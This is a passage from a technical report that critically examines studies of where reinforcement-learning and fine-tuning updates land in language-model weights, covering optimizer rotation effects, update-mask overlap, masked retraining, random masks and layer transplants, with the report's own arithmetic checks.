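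In experiments, Adam works better in the usual coordinates than in randomly rotated ones. Maes and colleagues found that rotating all the weights together slowed Adam's training by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and by 96% for a small image transformer. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse results when Adam trains GPT-2 in rotated coordinates. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports that even small rotations of the data can lead Adam to a worse linear classifier than gradient descent finds.

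But Adam trained GPT-2 faster when Maes and colleagues rotated each matrix from the standard basis to line up with the singular directions of its gradient. Random rotations among the weights leading into the same neuron did no harm.

To test whether the basis affects what a model learns as well as how fast, Devender Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but one in each pair had rotated query and key matrices. Both saw the same data in the same order. As a control for numerical error, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one ten-millionth.

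After one step with Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which a rotation cannot affect, differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated twins stayed as close as the control pair. These models learned modular addition from scratch, so the size of the difference may not be the same when fine-tuning a large model. The difference after the first Adam step should still occur there, because it follows from the algebra.

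The optimizer also influenced how many directions the updates used. Singh measured the effective rank of the change in the query–key product and found an average of 12.3 for SGD and 17.1 for Adam. The lower rank for SGD is consistent with the result of Mukherjee and colleagues, who found a much lower effective rank for SGD in reinforcement learning. Singh's finding also makes bf16 rounding less likely to be the sole cause of their result.

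### Rotating the model before training

Zhu and colleagues tested their claim that the pretrained model determines where updates occur by altering Qwen3-4B-Base before reinforcement learning without changing the function it computes. They rotated the value and output matrices within each head in layers 20 and 25, and also reordered the heads in layer 20. They then measured how many of the weights that changed in an ordinary run also changed in the altered run, and compared this with the overlap between two ordinary runs.

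The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers. It stayed high in all the others, which suggests that training otherwise proceeded normally. Zhu and colleagues describe the new level as "random" in the main text and "sub-random" in the appendix. They call the result "strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source" of the bias.

What the overlap between the two masks shows depends on how they were aligned. The paper's formula compares them position by position, and neither the main text nor the appendix describes a step that maps the altered run's changes back to the original axes. Without that step, the overlap could collapse even if training had done exactly the same thing in both runs.

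Head reordering is the clearest case. If one run's head 3 weights are moved to head 7's position, a position-by-position comparison matches head 3 in that run with head 7 in the other. Reordering doesn't affect Adam's steps, rounding or the curvature of the loss, so moving the heads back before comparing should restore the usual overlap. If every head moves, the uncorrected overlap may fall slightly below chance, because an unusually active head is never compared with itself (this report's reasoning).

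The same problem arises in layer 25, which had only the rotation. Suppose an ordinary run changes 20% of the weights in a head, each by one bf16 spacing of 0.000122 in a random direction. Rotating the finished update across 128 coordinates gives entries with a typical size of 0.000055, and about 26% of them would exceed a threshold of 0.000061 and count as changed. The sparsity would look similar, but the new positions would overlap with the old ones by only about 26%, the level expected by chance, even though both masks came from the same training run (this report's arithmetic).

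Rounding would also produce the collapse if weight size explains most of the original overlap. Each rotated weight mixes 128 old ones, so a position that held a small weight before the rotation may not hold one afterwards. The researchers trained with AdamW, so the rotation could also have changed the path of training. So at least three causes could have produced the result without curvature steering the updates.

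The theory gives no reason to expect that a rotation would disrupt the steering. Its argument relies on the size of the update, the gaps between singular values and the curvature of the loss along each direction, and the experiment's rotation scrambled the axes without changing any of these. If they alone determined where learning happened, the update would rotate with the model, and rotating it back would recover the original pattern (this report's reasoning).

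The altered model computed the same function as the original, so the function alone cannot determine which stored positions change, and the arrangement of the weights must also matter. This supports Zhu and colleagues if geometry is defined broadly enough to include the size of each weight, but it does not distinguish steering by curvature from the effects of rounding.

A few further comparisons would test whether the published collapse in overlap reflects learning. The easiest, which needs no new training, is to rotate the weights from before and after an ordinary run, round both sets to bf16, and compare the resulting mask with the original. If the overlap falls to chance there too, learning is not needed to explain the published collapse. A run in which only the heads are reordered would be a second check, because undoing the reordering should restore the overlap.

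For a run trained after a rotation, a researcher would have to rotate the weight difference back, since a map of ones and zeros cannot be rotated. The run would need fp32 master weights, because rounding a freshly rotated matrix to bf16 shifts a weight of 0.025 by about 0.14% on average, twice the relative movement in DeepScaleR's whole training run (this report's arithmetic). If the largest movements, once rotated back, were in the same weights as in the unrotated run, learning would have followed the rotated structure. If they were not, repeating the experiment with SGD would show whether Adam was responsible, because SGD should give the same model in either basis apart from numerical noise.

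### Measurements that survive a rotation

Rotating the axes does not change the norm of an update relative to the norm of the original weights. Yu and colleagues report this relative norm alongside sparsity for two models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point. On-policy distillation moved the weights by 0.0488% of their norm and left 83.0% of them visibly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on fixed data moved them by 0.8280% and left 26.6% visibly unchanged. By relative norm, supervised fine-tuning moved the model 17 times as far, and this comparison does not require a rule for what counts as zero.

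The singular values of the weight difference also stay the same when the coordinates are rotated, and they show that reinforcement-learning updates have some structure. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found the same profile across many matrices: one large singular value, a rapid drop, then a long, slow decline. Most of the squared norm lay outside the direction with the largest singular value.

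The scaling factors in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) imply that the strongest direction held about 18% of the update's squared norm in a Qwen model, 13% in a Llama model and 9% in a Mistral model. In a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the strongest direction would hold about 0.1% (both calculations are this report's). Scattered small movements would not produce the concentration seen in the three models.

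*GeoRA* (2026) compared random noise in a full matrix with random noise confined to a sparse set of positions, and found that sparsity alone did not concentrate the singular values. The actual reinforcement-learning update, however, had a few large singular values and a long tail of smaller ones.

A measurement that does not depend on the basis can still be uninformative. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues tried to reconstruct trained matrices by keeping the original singular values and changing only the singular directions. For a model trained with reinforcement learning first on spatial reasoning and then on robot control, this left a median of 1.8% of the change unexplained. A random update to a matrix whose longer side is 4,096 would leave about 1.6% (this report's arithmetic), so the small remainder is not evidence that reinforcement learning tends to preserve singular values.

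The researchers' other reconstructions, which used the strongest 90% of the directions, give more information about where the change lies. Keeping the space spanned by the original output directions left 45% of the change unexplained, keeping the space of input directions left 42%, and keeping both left 87%. The change therefore did not just rearrange connections within the dominant directions. The paper gives no matching figures for a random update, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning favors the weaker directions.

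The cosine similarity between two runs' weight differences also stays the same if both models undergo the same rotation, so the near-zero values that Wu and colleagues found do not depend on the choice of axes. Mask overlap can change under such a rotation.

For attention heads, the change in the product of the value and output matrices is safer still, because rescaling one matrix against the other does not affect it. Theus and colleagues use this product, together with the query–key product, as the standard description of a head. A claim that training changed a particular head can therefore hold in every equivalent version of the model, but whether the change appears in the head's output matrix or its value matrix may depend on which version the developer stored.

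## Do the changed weights carry what was learned?

A distorted update mask could still identify the weights that matter. Researchers test this by freezing some weights during training, or by copying part of a finished update into the starting model, and then measuring performance.

Such experiments can support three separate claims about a set of weights. The set is sufficient if training it alone, or inserting only its changes, produces the gain. It is necessary if freezing or reverting it eliminates the gain. Ordinary training used the set if the gain in an unrestricted run came from changes to those weights. When many different sets are each sufficient, no single one has to be necessary, and an unrestricted run may have relied on a mixture of them.

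Restoring every changed weight in a published bf16 model gives back the starting model exactly. The full mask therefore always accounts for the whole gain, so testing it is trivial. An informative test needs to use only part of the mask, a new training run or the fp32 master weights.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured that training only the changed weights would give almost the same model as training all of them, in both accuracy and weight values. They tested this in four steps:

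1. Train the model with every weight free to move.
2. Compare it with the starting model to get the update mask.
3. Return to the starting model and train again with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the mask.
4. Compare the two trained models.

They used DPO on Tülu 3 8B and PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the latter with problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH.

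| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 15 |
| Weights that agree within 0.00001 | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Weights that agree within 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |
| Test score, all weights trained | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Test score, only changed weights trained | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO score averages five tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the PRIME score is accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500. The retrained models matched or beat the originals on every DPO test and at every MATH500 difficulty level. The largest gain was 5.2 points, on the hardest MATH500 problems. But by this report's arithmetic, the overall PRIME gain is 12 problems, little more than the standard error of a single score, so the results are better evidence that the retrained models equal the originals than that they improve on them.

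### How demanding is the agreement?

Full agreement at a tolerance of 0.0001 is weak evidence, because the training could hardly have moved most weights that far. If the DPO dataset holds about 270,000 pairs (an assumption, since the paper does not give its size), one pass takes about 2,100 steps. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first tenth of the run and then falls linearly, so it averages about half the peak. A weight that Adam pushed in the same direction at every step would move about 0.0005. With steps in random directions, it would typically move only 0.000013, less than a seventh of the tolerance. Doubling the dataset would raise that to 0.000019. For PRIME, even 3,500 steps at the full learning rate would typically move a weight only 0.00003. All these figures are this report's estimates.

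The untrained starting model would therefore pass nearly the same test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement-learning experiments, reports two runs in which no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the limit would be 0.0002, and a check with that tolerance would treat the models before and after training as identical.

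The bf16 format makes the test stricter for weights above about 0.0156 in magnitude. Neighbouring bf16 values in that range are at least 0.00012 apart, so agreement within 0.0001 means exact equality. Most of these weights would still pass, because they need to move at least 0.00006 before their bf16 values change. The missing control is a comparison of the starting model with the fully trained one at the same tolerance.

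The 94.0% figure uses the finer tolerance and is more informative, but the experiment's design guaranteed much of the agreement. Weights outside the mask had barely changed in the full run, and the second run froze them, so they had to match. If the mask covered 18.6% of the weights, the share that changed in the released Tülu 3 8B model, then 81.4% agreement was guaranteed, and about a third of the retrained weights ended more than 0.00001 from their values in the full run.

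The highest possible agreement would have been lower for other masks of the same size. The table gives this maximum for each mask, assuming every retrained weight moved exactly as it did in the full run. These figures are this report's calculations, and the third row also assumes that only weight size and random movement determine which weights visibly change.

| Model compared with the full run | Highest possible agreement |
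|---|---|
| Starting model, without retraining | 81% |
| Random 18.6% of weights retrained | 85% |
| Smallest 18.6% of weights retrained | about 93% |
| Changed weights retrained | 100% (measured: 94.0%) |

Training with a random mask would give low agreement in weight values even if the model learned the task equally well, because the mask would freeze most of the weights that had changed. A mask that selects small weights, chosen without any training, could come close to the measured agreement. Agreement in weight values therefore favours a mask built from the weights that changed, and test scores give a fairer comparison between masks.

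Rounding also helps explain why the retraining worked. Because the model computes with the bf16 copy, freezing a weight whose bf16 value never changed during the full run makes almost no difference. The second run therefore nearly repeats the first, whether or not the changed weights form a special subnetwork (this report's reasoning).

The masked run did not exactly repeat the full run, since its DPO training loss was consistently lower. Some of the weights frozen by the mask had changed temporarily in the full run, and others had changed by less than the tolerance. The mask also records which weights differed from their starting values after the model had seen all the data, so it can filter out changes that later batches reversed.

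The experiment supports the claim that training only the changed weights is enough to learn the task. To show that other weights would not have worked as well, Mukherjee and colleagues would also have needed to retrain with a random mask of equal density and with one matched on weight magnitude.

### Random masks can learn too

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tests random masks on smaller models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Only a random 1% of the weights in each tensor were trained, on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. With 20 different masks, nearly every run matched or beat full training. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.005, as expected by chance, so the successful runs did not share a subnetwork.

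Training as little as 0.05% of the weights gave performance close to that of full training, but performance fell sharply at 0.01% and below. Location still mattered at a coarser scale, since training only the first or last layer did worse than training weights scattered at random through the model.

However, full training used a learning rate of 0.000001, while the 1% masks used 0.0001. The higher rate makes sense under Adam, because moving 1% of the weights 100 times as far produces roughly the same initial change in the loss, but it gives the whole update about ten times the norm. At the higher rate, a single full-size step also changes the bf16 value of a weight of 0.025, so rounding hides much less (this report's arithmetic). Masked runs collapsed more often than full ones, and each lasted only 100 to 150 steps.

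The paper explains the result with the Fisher information matrix. If only a few combinations of weights strongly affect the model's outputs, and each combination is spread over many weights, then a large enough random subset can reproduce nearly any useful change. As support, it reports that gradients from 150 steps had an effective rank of about 44. This is some evidence that the gradients overlap, but with only 150 of them the rank could not have exceeded 150. The paper does not directly test whether the important combinations are spread over many weights.

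The results with random masks weaken the inference from the retraining experiment. A mask may be sufficient only because almost any mask would be, in which case its success doesn't show which weights an unrestricted run used. A direct comparison would still need to use the same models, learning rates and mask densities as the original experiment.

### Masks chosen before training

Zhu and colleagues avoided hindsight by choosing their masks from the pretrained weights alone. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model with DAPO and a learning rate of 0.000001. One mask contained the half of the weights they classed as principal, and another contained the remaining, non-principal weights. They also tried a mask of the small weights, a mask combining the small and non-principal weights, and a random mask with the same density as the combined mask in each layer.

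| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average score, 320 steps | Average score, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The scores are averages over four mathematics tests. The researchers also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model. The run restricted to small or non-principal weights followed the unrestricted run most closely, while divergence rose slowly in the principal-only run. They take this to confirm that their theory identifies the weights reinforcement learning needs.

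The random mask is the best check on that conclusion because it trained as many weights as the union mask. It scored 0.9 points lower than the union mask after 320 steps and 1.5 points lower after 500. Nearly all of the gap at 500 steps came from the AIME 2024 competition, where the union mask scored 40.3% and the random mask 34.7%. The two tied on MATH500, and the random mask was slightly ahead on AMC 2023. At 320 steps, AIME 2024 contributed almost nothing to the gap.

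Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 answers per AIME problem, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 5.6 points. Random differences between training runs could explain it, and the tables give one result per mask with no error bars. After 320 steps, the small weights alone even outscored the larger union that contains them by about half a point. An advantage of about one point for the chosen locations is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

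The principal-only run scored about 1.5 points below the run with the other half of the weights. The two masks are the same size, which makes the comparison fairer, but no run used a random 50% mask, so it is unclear whether the principal weights are worse than average for training or the others are better.

Rounding could produce the same ranking. Principal weights tend to be large, so they need more steps before their bf16 values change. A principal-only run would change the bf16 copy more slowly, which would slow both the rise in KL divergence and the learning, even if curvature had no effect. Repeating the runs with stochastic rounding, or with principal and non-principal masks matched on weight size, would separate the effect of rounding from that of curvature (this report's reasoning).

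All the masked runs used the same learning rate as full training. With Adam, training half the weights at an unchanged rate roughly halves the initial progress per step if the useful gradients are evenly spread. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from slower training rather than from freezing weights that mattered. Even the principal-only model finished about three points below the unrestricted one. The tables omit the starting model's score, so they do not show what share of the full-training gain the principal-only model achieved.

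In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues forced training toward the dominant directions with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA whose add-on matrices start from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights. They compared it with ordinary LoRA at three learning rates and, on the 1.5-billion-weight model, three add-on sizes. PiSSA brought no clear gain and often collapsed earlier at the higher rates. This fits their theory, but PiSSA also starts from different matrix values, so the same learning rate can move the full matrix by a different amount. Isolating the effect of direction would require comparing the two methods at equal update norm (this report's reasoning).

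### Reverting and transplanting parts of an update

Freezing some weights shows what training can achieve without changing them. Other weights may compensate, so a successful frozen run does not show which weight changes an unrestricted run relied on. Reverting part of the update after an unrestricted run tests that more directly.

In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took models trained with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation and replaced their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, with those of the starting model. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so the gains in these finished models did not depend on changes to the embeddings.

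They also transplanted parts of the update into the starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using either the feed-forward or the attention matrices from up to 17 neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 rose most with updates from the middle layers, and feed-forward updates helped more than attention updates. Reinforcement learning had changed the bottom and top layers considerably more than distillation had, yet transplanting those layers brought smaller gains. The size of a layer's weight change was a poor predictor of how much it improved accuracy.

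The design somewhat favours the middle layers. A window centred on the first layer contains only nine layers, because none lie below it, while a middle window contains 17. The windows near the top are full-sized, so this does not explain the decline there. The transplants were also not matched by norm or number of weights, which matters when comparing feed-forward and attention matrices (this report's reasoning).

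Transplanting whole modules has two advantages over using update masks. Rotating the value and output matrices within a head does not change the transplant's effect, because both matrices remain in the same attention module. The result also does not depend on a rule for which individual weights count as changed.

Cai and colleagues then divided each update by singular direction instead of by layer. The strongest 10% of directions, rescaled to a common norm, recovered more than 95% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. In one 1.5-billion-weight model, these directions raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, while the weakest half reached about 30%. But the researchers did not rescale the weak directions, so the comparison does not separate a direction's quality from how far the weights moved along it.

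*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested individual entries in a similar way. It kept only a share of an update's entries (the largest, the smallest or a random selection) and set the rest to zero. Keeping the largest 10% gave the best performance for one update, but for another, performance was still improving as the share approached 50%. Keeping only the smallest entries sharply reduced performance at every share tested.

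The last result may be an artifact if the researchers subtracted bf16 files. If 70% of an update's entries are zero, the smallest half are all zeros, so keeping only that half restores the starting model. Its poor performance would then not be evidence of whether small movements in the master weights matter (this report's reasoning). Comparing the largest entries with a random selection avoids this extreme case, but the largest entries also account for more of the total movement.

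*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) used both transplants and freezing on models that process images and text. The transplants located the gains in the middle and late layers but, as the paper notes, did not show that those layers are necessary. The researchers therefore repeated the reinforcement learning with one region frozen at a time. Freezing the late layers substantially reduced performance, while freezing the early layers gave better results than unrestricted training. The drop from freezing the late layers is stronger evidence than a transplant alone because it shows that the other layers could not fully replace them under the same training settings.

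Weight differences can mislead even at the level of layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and found that shifts in a layer's internal representations did not correspond to the size of its weight change. A layer's weights can change little while the layer still processes information differently, perhaps because its inputs from earlier layers have changed.

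### What an unrestricted run used

Tracking a mask over time, like retraining or using preset masks, does not settle whether unrestricted training relied on particular individual weights. *PRISM* (2026) counted weights that had moved by more than 1% of their original size. The share grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5% or 6% at step 960, and the paper concludes that the set of active weights is "emergent, not predetermined". But a fixed set of weights moving steadily would also produce a growing count, as more of them passed the 1% threshold. The threshold is also easier for small weights to pass, since a weight of 0.01 passes after moving 0.0001, while a weight of 0.1 has to move 0.001 (this report's arithmetic).

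A better test would start from the fp32 master weights of an ordinary run, provided they perform about as well as their bf16 copy, which they sometimes do not. It would revert the weights in the update mask, then separately revert a control set with the same magnitudes and total squared movement. If reverting the mask removed much more of the gain than reverting the control set, the location of the masked weights would matter beyond their magnitudes and how far they moved.

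The result would still need careful interpretation because changes can depend on one another. If two weights contribute only when both have moved, reverting either one removes the whole benefit, so each appears to account for all of it. Inserting the same changes into the starting model, as well as reverting them in the trained one, would help reveal such dependence (this report's reasoning).
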